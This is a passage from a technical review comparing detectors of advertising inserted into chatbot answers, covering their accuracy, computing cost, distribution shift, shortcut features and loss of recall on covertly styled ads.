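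A rule that flags an answer if any token is tagged as advertising is sensitive to stray errors. If the detector tagged the word "Braun" as an advertised item in an organic answer about coffee makers, it would flag the whole answer. A developer could instead require three ad tokens in a row. The detector would then ignore the stray tag and still catch a ten-word ad, but it would miss an ad consisting only of a two-word brand name slipped into an organic sentence.

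A developer can make finer adjustments by using the model's probabilities. The model computes a probability for each of the seven tags, so a token's ad score can be one minus its probability of O. The score for the whole answer is then the highest ad score among its tokens. Raising the threshold for this score generally increases precision and reduces recall, and lowering it does the opposite.

### Comparing the detectors on the 2025 data

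The 2025 reference set contains 1,904 answers with ads and 4,316 without. The same models and prompts produced the ads in the training and test data. The last two columns give approximate numbers of answers, calculated from the precision and recall that Heineking and colleagues report.

| Detector | Unit it judges | Precision | Recall | F1 | Ads missed | Organic answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
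| SVM | Sentence | 0.470 | 0.812 | 0.595 | 358 | 1,740 |
| Random forest | Sentence | 0.883 | 0.914 | 0.898 | 164 | 230 |
| MiniLM | Sentence pair | 0.976 | 0.938 | 0.957 | 119 | 44 |
| MPNet | Sentence pair | 0.992 | 0.926 | 0.958 | 141 | 14 |
| ModernBERT | Sentence pair | 0.964 | 0.977 | 0.971 | 44 | 70 |
| BERT | Token | 0.987 | 0.983 | 0.985 | 32 | 25 |
| ModernBERT | Token | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 3 | 10 |

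The F1 scores of MiniLM and MPNet are nearly equal, but MiniLM flagged three times as many organic answers as MPNet and missed fewer ads. A user who wants the blocker to delete flagged text would probably prefer MPNet, while one who only wants suspicious passages highlighted might prefer MiniLM.

The two ModernBERT detectors provide the best evidence for labelling tokens because they come from the same family of models. The token version missed 3 ads and wrongly flagged about 10 organic answers, while the other version missed 44 and wrongly flagged 70. Heineking and colleagues suggest that the token version does better because it has the whole answer as context, so it can relate each token to all the others and, for example, link a positive adjective to a product name.

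The finer labels may help too. A 300-token answer gives a whole-answer classifier one label and a token classifier 300. The token labels also mark which words belong to the ad, so the model is less likely to learn an irrelevant difference between answers with and without ads, such as length.

The comparison can't separate these explanations because the token version of ModernBERT has both more context and finer labels than the pair version. The high whole-answer scores on the 2024 data suggest that a model can do very well without token labels, but those ads were shorter and came from one model and one prompt. Training ModernBERT on the 2025 answers with only a yes/no label for each answer would show how much the token labels help.

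### Asking a language model

A developer can also skip training and ask a general-purpose language model to find the advertising. Schmidt and colleagues gave GPT-4 the query and the answer and told it to return the products, brands and passages it identified as advertising. Their prompt contained no solved examples, an approach called zero-shot prompting. On the mixed 2024 test set, GPT-4 had a precision of 0.48 and a recall of 0.77, both far below MPNet's.

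Two smaller models did worse. Mistral 7B had a precision of 0.42 and a recall of 0.49, and Alpaca 7B had 0.36 and 0.54. Since about 35% of the answers contained ads, Alpaca's flags were hardly more accurate than flags placed at random. Schmidt and colleagues add that a majority vote of all three models would raise recall to 0.90, with a precision of 0.41. That recall is surprising because it is the highest that any majority vote could reach, given that the three recalls add up to 1.80 and a majority needs two votes. Reaching it would require that each ad found by any model was found by exactly two. The figure would fit better with a rule that flags an answer if any model does.

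Al Bouhairi and Alhamzeh tried few-shot prompting, which adds solved examples to the prompt. They gave Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with at least 70 billion parameters, four labelled texts and asked for a 1 or a 0. Accuracy on the 2024 data was 53% for Llama and 47% for Qwen, so both did worse than a program that never flags anything. (Their F1 scores appear to be averages over ads and organic answers, which makes accuracy easier to compare.)

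They then chose the examples separately for each test answer. A search program retrieved the five most similar answers with ads and the five most similar without, a second model ranked them, and the prompt included the best two of each kind. This raised accuracy to 62%, still slightly below the accuracy of never flagging an answer. However, the method has the practical advantage that a developer can respond to a new kind of ad by adding examples to the collection, without retraining anything.

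These scores can't be used to predict how a current language model would do, because GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 date from 2023 and 2024 and models have improved greatly since then. GPT-5.4's labels for ChildSafeAds don't show this either, because that dataset has no organic examples.

Part of the earlier gap between fine-tuned detectors and prompted models may persist even with much better models. A fine-tuned detector learns from thousands of examples to flag only inserted promotion, whereas a prompted model may also flag organic answers that read like advertising, as the human annotators did. A current model could therefore identify promotional language very well and still score below a small fine-tuned transformer on these labels.

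### Weighing accuracy against computing cost

An ad blocker would ideally run on the user's phone or in the browser, which avoids sending private conversations to another company. Heineking and colleagues included the random forest and the SVM for this reason, and they warn that end-user devices may not meet the hardware requirements of transformers. However, they compare only accuracy, not running time or battery use.

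Parameter counts give a rough idea of the memory a model needs. According to Al Bouhairi and Alhamzeh, MiniLM has 22.7 million parameters and MPNet has 109 million. A parameter normally takes four bytes, or one byte in a common compressed format. MiniLM would then need about 91 megabytes, or 23 compressed, and MPNet about 436 megabytes, or 109 compressed. Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, would need around 70 gigabytes even in the compressed format, so it has to run on a server.

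By this estimate, MiniLM is small enough to store on almost any phone, but it may not run fast enough there. A pair classifier must process nine pairs for a ten-sentence answer, ideally before the user starts reading. Developers of a browser extension should time MiniLM on a cheap phone before they settle for a random forest. The forest wrongly flagged about five times as many organic answers as MiniLM on the 2025 data, and it loses much more recall when advertisers change their style.

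Very large classifiers are hard to justify on a phone. In experiments by Kamani and colleagues, moving from DeBERTa-v3-base to DeBERTa-v3-large raised accuracy from 0.9942 to 0.9960, a difference of roughly five answers on a test set of about 2,600. They recommend the large model only where detection quality matters most, because it takes more computing power to run.

Computing requirements matter less to a regulator or researcher who checks a fixed collection of answers on a server. The ModernBERT token classifier is the strongest candidate for that work. It marks the suspicious words, so a person can check each flag without reading the whole answer.

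A blocker could also combine two detectors by running a random forest on every answer and a transformer only on those the forest flags. At the threshold Heineking and colleagues used, the forest would have flagged about 1,970 of the 6,220 test answers, cutting the number the transformer had to process by two thirds. But the 164 ads that the forest missed would not have reached the transformer, so the pair's recall could not exceed the forest's 0.914. Lowering the forest's threshold would send more of those ads to the transformer, along with more organic answers.

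## How detectors fail before anyone tries to evade them

Detectors with near-perfect scores on the 2024 data do much worse on the 2025 data, even though the newer ads were not designed to evade them. The clearest evidence is Touché's 2025 competition, in which four teams' detectors classified 6,748 new answers, 2,055 of which contained ads. The best F1 score was 0.773. The teams had trained their detectors mainly on the 2024 data. Only Kim, Coelho and colleagues (*TeamCMU at Touché*, 2025) had added much to it, using further ads and neutral product descriptions written by language models.

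The table shows some of the scores that Kiesel and colleagues published, with approximate error counts calculated from them. The last row is the organisers' own detector, which they trained on the 2025 data.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Ads missed | Organic answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-base with the user's query | 0.788 | 0.758 | 0.773 | 500 | 420 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.983 | 0.473 | 0.639 | 1,080 | 17 |
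| DeBERTa-v3-base with added training examples | 0.945 | 0.479 | 0.636 | 1,070 | 57 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.985 | 0.460 | 0.627 | 1,110 | 14 |
| MiniLM, the organisers' baseline | 0.728 | 0.482 | 0.580 | 1,060 | 370 |
| MPNet | 0.399 | 0.917 | 0.556 | 170 | 2,840 |
| Few-shot Llama 3.1 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 2,054 | 1 |
| ModernBERT trained on the 2025 data | 0.953 | 0.979 | 0.966 | 44 | 99 |

The DeBERTa-v3-large and RoBERTa-large detectors both come from Kamani and colleagues. The DeBERTa detector had reached an F1 of 0.995 on the 2024 data, but on the new answers it missed more than half of the ads, though it raised hardly any false alarms. An MPNet detector by Dutta and colleagues shows the same pattern, with a precision of 0.977 and a recall of 0.346. These detectors had probably learned what one model's ads look like. Few organic answers resemble those ads, so precision stays high,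 but many of the new ads don't resemble them either. Someone using such a detector to block ads would notice few mistakes and might conclude that it works.

The F1 scores in the middle of the ranking make those detectors look better than they are. Since 30.5% of the answers contained ads, a program that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.467. Another MPNet submission, by Dutta and colleagues, got this score, with a recall of 1.000 and a precision of 0.305. Six of the 16 ranked detectors, including baselines, scored lower. The MPNet in the table, by Al Bouhairi and Alhamzeh, beat the flag-everything score by 0.089 but flagged about 60% of the organic answers.

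### Why this points to distribution shift

After Kiesel and colleagues trained ModernBERT on other answers from the 2025 collection, it found 97.9% of the new ads in the same test set. The text therefore contained enough information to detect the ads, but the detectors trained on the 2024 data had not learned to use it. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it is used on.

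ModernBERT is also newer than most of its competitors, so it helps to compare two versions of MiniLM trained on different data. The version trained on 2024 sentence pairs had a precision of 0.728 and a recall of 0.482 in the competition. Heineking and colleagues trained MiniLM by the same method on the 2025 data and got a precision of 0.976 and a recall of 0.938 on the public test answers. The larger training set may explain part of this gain, but the smaller 2024 set had been enough for excellent scores on answers of the same kind as its own.

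Almost everything changed between the two datasets, so we can't tell from the competition which change hurt the detectors most. Heineking and colleagues tested the effect of changing only the model. They had newer models insert the same products into the same answers with the same prompts, then tested detectors trained on the original 2025 ads. Recall fell from 0.938 to 0.871 for MiniLM and from 0.914 to 0.721 for the random forest, but barely fell for the two token classifiers. A chatbot provider could therefore weaken some detectors just by updating its model.

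Distribution shift can also cause false alarms instead of misses. Schmidt and colleagues held out each of the ten topics in the 2024 data in turn, training MiniLM on the other nine and testing it on the one left out. Precision fell from 0.99 on the mixed test set to between 0.73 (vacation) and 0.96 (restaurants), but recall stayed between 0.89 and 1.00. GPT-4 still wrote all the ads, so they resembled those in the training data, but the organic answers covered a new topic. A detector trained without vacation text may mistake ordinary travel language for promotion.

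A developer can notice distribution shift by labelling a few hundred answers from the system that the detector will monitor. The share of answers flagged can also be a warning sign, and it takes less work to check. DeBERTa-v3-large flagged about 15% of the competition's answers, half the share that actually contained ads. Without labels, however, a developer couldn't distinguish such a low rate from a real decline in advertising.

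With labels, the developer can also check whether a different threshold would solve the problem. It didn't for naive Bayes, a simple classifier that combines the evidence from individual words, because its scores barely separated ads from organic text. The organisers entered it with thresholds of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.40. As the threshold rose, recall fell from 0.968 to 0.257, but precision rose only from 0.307 to 0.367, little better than flagging at random.

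For the 2026 competition, Touché let teams train on the 2025 dataset and planned to test their detectors on more answers in the same format. Higher scores would therefore not show that detectors have become better at detecting ads from a new source.

### The detector that flagged two answers

The few-shot Llama 3.1 detector by Al Bouhairi and Alhamzeh flagged only two of the 6,748 answers, one of them correctly. Judging by its earlier results, the language model could probably recognise advertising. On the 2024 data, it classified 53% of the answers correctly, and its recall averaged over ads and organic answers was 0.61. With 35% of the answers containing ads, these figures imply that it found about 88% of the ads and wrongly flagged about 66% of the organic answers, so it flagged nearly three quarters of all answers.

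Subtler ads can't explain a fall from three quarters to almost nothing, because the detector should still have flagged many organic answers. A technical fault is more likely. Llama was told to answer 1 or 0, and its output was limited to one token. If that token was a space or the first word of a sentence, the program may have recorded "no ad". The submitted version may also have used a different model or prompt from the paper's.

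A developer would notice such a fault by running a dozen blatant ads through the whole system and reading the raw output, or by checking what share of answers the system flagged. Without such a check, the score of 0.001 is only weak evidence of how well a language model can recognise ads.

### Shortcuts in wording and layout

A shortcut is a feature that separates ads from organic text in the training data but has no necessary connection with advertising. In the 2024 ads, GPT-4's stock opening "for those who" appears 399 times and "alternatively" 54 times. Together they cover at most 7.5% of the 6,041 ads, so a detector with recall above 0.9 must also rely on other regularities. Schmidt and colleagues limit their results to GPT-4's advertising style at the time and to their one prompt. Kim and colleagues suspected that a simple DeBERTa classifier had learned shortcuts, because it reached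 about 98% accuracy on held-out 2024 answers but failed on ads that were more naturally embedded.

Models other than GPT-4 use the stock phrases too. When Heineking and colleagues later had other models write ads in several styles, they banned "consider" and "for those" as openings for the covert, rational ads.

Even ModernBERT, which did well on the competition's test set, relies on shortcuts. Kiesel and colleagues examined its decisions in the other half of the competition, where teams generated answers to 100 queries, both with and without ads. They read up to 100 answers per submission, mostly ones ModernBERT had misclassified. The teams tried to make their ads hard to detect, so the number of ads ModernBERT missed is a poor guide to how often it would miss ordinary ads, but its false alarms on ad-free answers are informative.

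Bold type or headline formatting led to 26 of these false alarms, 21 of them in answers from Kim and colleagues. ModernBERT's precision on that team's answers was 0.821, which means it wrongly flagged about half of the 100 that had no ads. The verb "consider" led to another 13 false alarms, and very positive wording led to 8. Advice such as "consider how much space you have" (an invented example) promotes nothing, but many inserted ads use the same verb.

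Kamani and colleagues found similar errors on the 2024 data. Their DeBERTa-v3-large model flagged a biographical description containing "FORM, a holistic wellness program" and "community-driven". It also flagged a list of travel sites containing "best deals" and "user-friendly". The researchers attribute both errors to surface keywords. This is plausible, but reading a flagged answer does not prove which words caused the flag.

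A developer can check which features a detector relies on, without new labels, by changing one feature at a time and recomputing the score. Removing the bold type from a flagged answer leaves its meaning intact, so if the flag disappears, it depended on the formatting. Replacing "consider" with "think about" tests the verb in the same way. The developer can also insert "for those who" into organic sentences where it promotes nothing and see whether the score rises.

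### Ads that blend into the answer

Some ads are hard to detect because the product is almost the same as the subject of the query. Kiesel and colleagues found 20 such misses in their sample. One answer advertised the "PlayStation 4 console" to a user who had asked about playing online games on a PS4, and another advertised "UnitedHealthcare" to someone looking for that company's app. Schmidt and colleagues had already seen this in the 2024 data, where nearly all the ads that MiniLM and MPNet missed were closely related to the query, such as an ad for "PNC Virtual Wallet" in response to "pnc online".

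An ad may contain few signs that a detector could use, as an example from Touché shows. The user asks whether chocolate-covered strawberries are a popular dessert for special occasions. The answer says they are, but the same sentence includes a seven-word ad, "a gourmet treat from Choc on Choc", right after it names the strawberries. The subject doesn't change, and only the seller's name and the word "gourmet" suggest promotion.

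Developers can check for this weakness by measuring how similar each advertised product is to its query, for instance by counting shared words. They can then report recall separately for close and distant matches. Overall recall may be high mainly because the detector catches ads for mismatched products, like the mortgage offered to someone who wanted an online account. Close matches are probably more common in real advertising, because advertisers pay to reach interested users.

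ModernBERT also missed ads whose product qualities were spread through the answer. A sentence-pair classifier scores only two sentences at a time, and each pair may contain too little praise to cross the threshold. Other missed ads opened with "additionally", "in addition" or "for example", which present the product as a continuation of the advice. Breaking down recall by the number of separate ad passages and by each ad's first words reveals both weaknesses. The character positions in the 2025 labels make this easy.

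Generic products caused another 20 misses. When a team had to advertise an unbranded product, such as a "health insurance plan", its model sometimes attached the advertised qualities to a different entity, and ModernBERT classified the answer as organic. It is doubtful whether this is the detector's mistake, because the answer no longer promotes the intended product. Before counting such an answer as a miss, a developer should check whether the product and its qualities appear together. If they don't, the label may need correcting instead.

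Detectors also catch some ads only narrowly. Kamani and colleagues describe two that DeBERTa-v3-large classified correctly but with low confidence. One, for Fox live streaming, invited the user to "unveil a world of entertainment", and the other praised a property manager's "secure and efficient self-guided touring technology". Neither contained a direct call to action such as "sign up now". With a slightly higher threshold, the model could miss both, so developers can review the lowest-scoring ads to see which kinds it is most likely to miss.

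Adding a second detector helps less if both miss the same ads. Heineking and colleagues measured this overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of ads that both detectors missed divided by the number that at least one missed. MiniLM and MPNet had the highest overlap, averaging 0.45 across ten test sets, and most detectors had their highest overlap with others of their own type. A developer who wants to recheck doubtful answers with a second detector should therefore choose one that works differently from the first, such as a token classifier alongside a sentence-pair classifier.

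A detector can correctly flag an answer as containing an ad but misidentify which words belong to the ad. On the 2025 reference set, the ModernBERT token classifier had an F1 of 0.997 for recognising answers with ads but only 0.798 for marking the product, the advertiser and the remaining ad text. A blocker that deleted only the marked words could leave part of the ad in place. Comparing the marked positions with the labelled ones reveals these errors, and Touché made finding the exact ad text a separate task in 2026.

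### Organic text that reads like advertising

False alarms are especially common when the query is commercial. Schmidt and colleagues report that for "jetbluevacations", MPNet flagged a description, which no researcher had inserted, of how JetBlue Vacations makes booking easier and offers "a seamless planning process". Such wording can come from the company's own pages, but false alarms also occur without a brand. For "ladies shorts", MiniLM flagged a passage about styles that range from casual to elegant, "ensuring there's something for everyone".

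The competition provides a rough test of how a detector reacts to copied web text. Instead of writing an answer, the organisers' baseline generator copied the most relevant passage from a collection of web documents. When it had a product to advertise, it added a sentence with the template "For those interested in …, consider looking at …". ModernBERT caught 99.6% of these ads, as one would expect from the wording. But its precision was only 0.796, which means it also flagged about 68 of the 100 passages without an added ad.

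Some of these passages may not have been promotional. ModernBERT was trained on chatbot answers, and it may have flagged unedited web text because it differed from those answers in other ways. Either way, its false-alarm rate of about 2% on ordinary chatbot answers in the competition's test set does not apply to a system that copies long passages from its sources.

A developer can find the problem by calculating the false-alarm rate separately for queries with a brand name, other shopping queries and queries with no commercial purpose. If the retrieved documents are available, the developer can also search them for each flagged sentence. A close match shows where the wording came from, but not whether anyone paid to have the document retrieved. Human annotators also saw advertising in about half of the organic answers they checked, so whether a flag counts as an error depends on what the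 detector is meant to detect.

### Promotion or a change of author

A detector might also learn to recognise a change of model instead of the promotion. In the datasets, a search engine's model wrote each organic answer, and a different model usually inserted the ad. This is an inference from the design of the data, and no experiment described here tests it directly.

The 2024 data are particularly open to this shortcut. Schmidt and colleagues kept only answers in which GPT-4 had altered a single sentence, and that sentence always contained the ad. A training pair was therefore labeled "ad" exactly when it included a GPT-4 sentence, and there were no examples of GPT-4 inserting a neutral one.

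Recall falls with newer inserting models, which fits this suspicion, but it would also fall if those models wrote subtler promotion. More useful evidence comes from the competition's generated answers, because one model often wrote both the answer and the ad. Dutta and colleagues had a fine-tuned Mistral model write a single paragraph that answered the question and mentioned the product. ModernBERT still found 83% of the ads from their first version and 72% from their second, with at most one false alarm, so it can't have depended entirely on a change of author.

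ModernBERT also doesn't seem to have relied only on the style of particular models. A Qwen model wrote some of the ads in the detector's training data, and Kamani and colleagues used Qwen models to generate answers with and without ads. If Qwen's style alone had triggered the detector, it would have flagged both kinds. It found at least 91% of the ads but flagged only about 4 and 10 of the 100 ad-free answers from the two Qwen systems.

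The detectors trained on the 2024 data are more concerning. On the competition's test set, where different models usually wrote the answer and the ad, DeBERTa-v3-large and the detector by Kim and colleagues found nearly the same share of ads, 47.3% and 47.9%. On the ads from the second Mistral system, which wrote both the answers and the ads, DeBERTa-v3-large found 31% and the other detector 62%. Kim and colleagues had trained theirs partly on subtle ads and neutral product descriptions all written by GPT-4o, so it could not tell those examples apart by which model wrote them.

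This pattern would be expected if DeBERTa-v3-large relied on the change of author. But the added training data also contained subtler ads, some written by an earlier Mistral model, and either difference could explain the result. The Mistral system had also learned to hide its ads, so its output is an imperfect comparison for the ordinary insertions in the test set.

A detector may be picking up the change of author where a model inserted an ad, rather than the promotion itself. Such a detector could miss ads from a commercial chatbot that writes its answer and the promotion in one pass. A developer can get a first indication by comparing recall on such answers with recall on inserted ads for the same products and queries. A direct test also needs neutral sentences added by the inserting model, so that the detector has to distinguish promotion from editing.

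## How detection falls when the ad is written in another style

An advertiser may be able to evade a detector just by writing ads in a different style, without knowing how the detector works. To test this, Heineking and colleagues trained detectors on the 2025 dataset, as the developer of an ad blocker might, then had language models rewrite the test ads. Most of the detectors missed far more of the rewritten ads than of the originals. The exception was the ModernBERT token classifier, which always found at least 98.8% of the rewritten ads.

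### Four styles of ad

Marketing researchers often divide ads into hard-sell and soft-sell. A hard-sell ad argues openly for the product's advantages, while a soft-sell ad works indirectly, through mood and images. Heineking and colleagues point out that this division mixes how openly an ad promotes the product with what the ad appeals to, and they treat the two as separate dimensions.

The first dimension is explicitness. An overt ad is meant to attract attention, for example with very positive wording or by taking up a large part of the answer. A covert ad hides its promotional purpose, for example by naming the product as one option among several. The second dimension is the type of appeal. A rational appeal lists features, such as a lower price or a longer battery life. An emotional appeal is meant to evoke feelings such as joy, nostalgia, fear (as in insurance advertising) or sympathy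 (as in charity appeals).

These invented ads show the four combinations for the cold brew bottle in Touché's sample answer:

| | Rational appeal | Emotional appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Overt | "The Cold Brew Tea Bottle from Bird & Blend beats them all, with a huge 750 ml capacity and tea tools included!" | "Fall in love with summer mornings again! The gorgeous Cold Brew Tea Bottle from Bird & Blend makes every sip a little holiday." |
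| Covert | "Cold brew also works without a machine, in a jar or in a 750 ml bottle like Bird & Blend's Cold Brew Tea Bottle." | "Filling Bird & Blend's Cold Brew Tea Bottle the night before can make for a slower, calmer morning." |

The covert-rational ad could be mistaken for a useful tip. It names the product and gives its size, as the organic part of the same answer does for a coffee maker.

The four tested styles leave out other approaches an advertiser could try, such as moral appeals, which marketing textbooks describe as addressing beliefs about what is right. Zhang and colleagues arrived at a different set of four when they paired 1,986 real queries with ads and had a language model explain how it would connect the two. The explanations fell into clusters based on shared values, a shared lifestyle, emotional relief, and shared precision or craftsmanship. Only emotional relief closely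 matches one of the categories used by Heineking and colleagues. The clusters describe the model's stated reasoning, so the finished ads may differ less in wording than the explanations do. Still, a detector that works on the four tested styles could miss an ad that uses craftsmanship to link a careful essay to a well-made watch.

### One set of ads in nine new versions

The experiment started from the reference set, which has 1,904 answers with ads and 4,316 without. The prompts used to generate the original ads did not specify an advertising style. Heineking and colleagues wrote a new prompt for each of the four styles. Each prompt included the user's query, the answer without an ad, the product, its selling points and the advertiser. For the covert-rational style, they instructed the model to mention the product briefly and inconspicuously, and allowed it to leave out selling points that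 didn't fit. They revised the prompts several times to remove repeated phrases and make the styles more distinct.

They also used two groups of models to write the ads. The older group had models used for the 2025 dataset, such as GPT-4o, and the newer group had GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, two Llama 4 models and gpt-oss-120b. Combining four style prompts with the two groups gave eight test sets. For a ninth, the newer models used the original prompts, which shows the effect of changing only the models.

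Each set contains a new version of each of the 1,904 ads, for the same product and in the same answer. The 4,316 organic answers stayed the same, and nobody retrained the detectors. Any fall in recall must therefore come from the new ad text, not from harder products or queries.

The experiment does not fully separate the effect of style from the effect of model. The company that hosted the open-weight models had withdrawn three of the original six, so Heineking and colleagues substituted related models, such as Qwen 3 for Qwen 2.5. These substitutions could explain part of the fall in detection on the "older" sets. Comparisons between the four styles avoid this problem because the same group of models wrote in all of them.

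### How far recall fell

The table gives recall for the covert-rational style, which was the hardest for nearly every detector. The last column is an approximate count calculated from the recall in the previous column.

| Detector | Reference set | Newer models, original prompts | Older models, covert-rational | Newer models, covert-rational | Ads missed in that last set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
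| MiniLM, sentence pairs | 0.938 | 0.871 | 0.709 | 0.627 | 710 |
| MPNet, sentence pairs | 0.926 | 0.897 | 0.651 | 0.592 | 777 |
| ModernBERT, sentence pairs | 0.977 | 0.962 | 0.855 | 0.808 | 366 |
| Random forest | 0.914 | 0.721 | 0.461 | 0.430 | 1,085 |
| SVM | 0.812 | 0.703 | 0.539 | 0.508 | 937 |
| BERT, tokens | 0.983 | 0.979 | 0.943 | 0.905 | 181 |
| ModernBERT, tokens | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.989 | 21 |

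Changing the ad's style lowered MiniLM's recall more than changing the models did. Recall fell by 0.067 when only the models changed, by 0.229 when the older models used the covert-rational prompt, and by 0.311 when both the models and the prompt changed. MPNet's evasion score, the share of ads it missed, rose from 0.074 to 0.408, or from about one ad in fourteen to two in five.

Detection fell the most for the random forest, which missed more than half of the ads in the new style. Its precision also fell, from 0.883 to 0.780, because it found fewer ads while still wrongly flagging the same 230 or so organic answers.

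The SVM's recall seems to have fallen less than the forest's, ending at 0.508. But the SVM also flagged about 40% of the organic answers, so an answer with a covert-rational ad was only slightly more likely to be flagged than one without an ad.

Both token classifiers did much better than the detectors that classify sentences or sentence pairs. The token classifier based on the older BERT found 90.5% of the hardest ads, while the sentence-pair detector based on ModernBERT found 80.8%, so newer architecture doesn't explain the difference. As on the reference set, the advantage could come from processing the whole answer or from the more detailed training labels.

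### What an odds ratio of 0.165 means

Heineking and colleagues compared each new test set with the reference set by calculating an odds ratio. Their worked example is MiniLM on covert-emotional ads from the newer models:

| Test set | Found | Missed | Odds of finding an ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert-emotional, newer models | 1,355 | 549 | 1,355 / 549 ≈ 2.47 |
| Reference | 1,785 | 119 | 1,785 / 119 = 15.0 |

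odds ratio = 2.47 / 15.0 ≈ 0.165

MiniLM found about 94% of the ads in the reference set but only about 71% of those in the new set, so it missed ads more than four times as often.

A ratio of 1 would mean that the change of style and models made no difference. To check whether chance could explain a ratio below 1, the researchers calculated a 95% confidence interval. The standard formula works on the logarithm of the odds ratio (OR):

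ln(OR) ± 1.96 × √(1/1,355 + 1/549 + 1/1,785 + 1/119)

Converted back from logarithms, the interval is 0.13 to 0.20, which is far from 1. Heineking and colleagues made 63 such comparisons, one for each of seven detectors on each of nine test sets. About three would look significant by chance even if no detector's performance had changed, so they applied a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%.

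The calculation treats the two test sets as independent, although every new ad has a counterpart for the same product in the same answer. If a detector tends to miss the same products in both versions, the interval overstates the uncertainty. A test for matched pairs might therefore find a few more significant differences.

Odds ratios can mislead when a detector is nearly perfect. The ModernBERT token classifier missed 3 ads on the reference set and 22 on the same covert-emotional set. Its odds ratio is about 0.135, which looks worse than MiniLM's 0.165, but it missed only 19 more ads than on the reference set, while MiniLM missed 430 more. ModernBERT's ratio is also very uncertain, with an interval from about 0.04 to 0.45, because it depends on just three misses in the reference set. The number of missed ads is more useful for choosing a detector.

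### Why covert ads are harder to find

Heineking and colleagues compared overt with covert ads in 28 cases, one for each combination of detector, model group and type of appeal. The overt ads were significantly easier to detect in 26 of them. They were also easier in the other two, but not significantly. Recall on the ads from the newer models shows the pattern:

| Detector | Overt-emotional | Overt-rational | Covert-emotional | Covert-rational |
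|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM, sentence pairs | 0.932 | 0.805 | 0.712 | 0.627 |
| MPNet, sentence pairs | 0.949 | 0.809 | 0.743 | 0.592 |
| ModernBERT, sentence pairs | 0.992 | 0.942 | 0.902 | 0.808 |
| Random forest | 0.711 | 0.674 | 0.431 | 0.430 |
| SVM | 0.724 | 0.627 | 0.552 | 0.508 |
| BERT, tokens | 0.991 | 0.973 | 0.926 | 0.905 |
| ModernBERT, tokens | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.988 | 0.989 |

Covert ads are harder to detect because they contain less praise and are probably shorter, so a detector that flags an answer for a single suspicious sentence or token has fewer chances to find one. Organic answers to shopping questions are full of plain product descriptions, and the detector learns from its training labels that these are not ads. This makes covert-rational ads even harder to detect, because they look very much like those descriptions.

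People who look for covert ads often have more evidence than the wording. In *CHASM* (2026), which deals with covert advertising on Chinese social media, annotators examine a post's image, text and comments before deciding whether it is an ad. A detector for chatbot answers has only the text and perhaps the query.

The comparison is weakened because Heineking and colleagues partly used the detectors to check the styles. They expected covert ads to be harder to detect, and they treat the lower recall as evidence that their prompts had produced covert ads. The same result can't also independently prove that covertness makes ads hard to detect. The experiment does show that ads written from the covert prompts are harder to find, which is what matters most to a developer. Showing that covertness is the reason would require human readers to rate how promotional each ad seemed without knowing which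 prompt had produced it.

Such ratings would also show whether the covert ads still promote anything, since some may be little more than a product name. An advertiser would gain little from evading a detector with a sentence that no longer sells the product. However, the marketing studies that Heineking and colleagues cite suggest that covert ads could lose little of their promotional effect, since customers often react more favourably to them than to overt ones.

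### Emotional wording and newer models

Emotional ads were significantly easier to detect than rational ones in 20 of 28 comparisons. Heineking and colleagues suggest that a model needs extra vocabulary to build an emotional story, which gives a detector more cues. For example, "a slower, calmer morning" stands out more than "750 ml" in a list of coffee makers.

On covert ads from the newer models, MPNet's recall was 0.743 for emotional ads and 0.592 for rational ones, while the random forest's was practically the same for both, 0.431 and 0.430. Extra vocabulary alone doesn't seem to explain MPNet's difference, because the random forest considers only which words occur and should have benefited too. A likely reason for the contrast is that the forest can use only words that marked ads in its training data, so "calmer" doesn't affect its prediction if it wasn't among them. MPNet had already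 learned from general text which words have similar meanings, so it can respond to emotional language that didn't appear in the training ads.

The same difference may explain why most of the transformers found more of the overt-emotional ads than of the ads in the style they were trained on. With the older models, MPNet's recall rose from 0.926 to 0.962, and it missed about 72 ads instead of 141. The products and answers were the same, so the more overt wording roughly halved the number of misses.

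The original prompts set no style, so the training ads probably ranged from loud to subtle. A detector trained on this mixture has to learn to catch subtle ads, which makes consistently loud ones easy for it. The random forest, however, was again limited by its fixed vocabulary. Its recall on overt-emotional ads was 0.811 with the older models and 0.711 with the newer ones, compared with 0.914 on the reference set.

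Ads written by newer models were harder to detect in 17 of 28 comparisons. Heineking and colleagues suggest that the newer models may follow the instruction to be covert more closely, or that their writing may lack the patterns the detectors learned. Following instructions more closely can't fully explain the drop, because MiniLM and the random forest also lost recall when the newer models used the original prompts, which didn't ask for covert ads. The random forest even lost recall on overt-emotional ads, which should have been easier to spot if the models were following instructions more closely.

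*About Authenticity in Information Retrieval* (Potthast, 2025) describes a similar difficulty in detecting machine-written text in general. Potthast, who also worked on the style experiment, argues that a modern model can write about one topic in a vast range of ways, depending on its prompt and settings. No training set can represent them all, so a detector may do very well on a benchmark but poorly on text from a model or prompt that wasn't covered in its training. The newer models in the style experiment date from 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since.

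### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment used the same organic answers throughout, so it measured how many new ads the detectors missed but not how often they would flag the ordinary writing of newer models. The ModernBERT token classifier's precision of 0.995 applies to answers that Brave, Copilot, Perplexity and YouChat gave before the 2025 dataset came out. If a chatbot's newer model uses more bold type or warmer language, the classifier might flag many answers without ads. A developer can measure this by collecting current systems' answers to the same queries and counting the flags, although an unlabelled ad in one of those answers would look like a false alarm.

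Lowering MiniLM's threshold would catch some of the 710 covert-rational ads it missed, but nobody has measured how many organic answers from newer models it would then flag.

Heineking and colleagues wrote their prompts from the point of view of an advertiser who wants to avoid detection, but they didn't use a detector's scores to choose or revise individual ads. An advertiser with access to the detector could keep rewriting an ad until it passed. The recall of 0.989 is therefore evidence that ModernBERT still detects ads after a general change of style, but recall could be much lower if advertisers used the detector's scores to revise their ads.

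The models always added their ads to finished answers, so a detector could find an ad in any style by recognising where the author changed. Such a detector would look robust in all nine test sets, which could account for some of ModernBERT's success.

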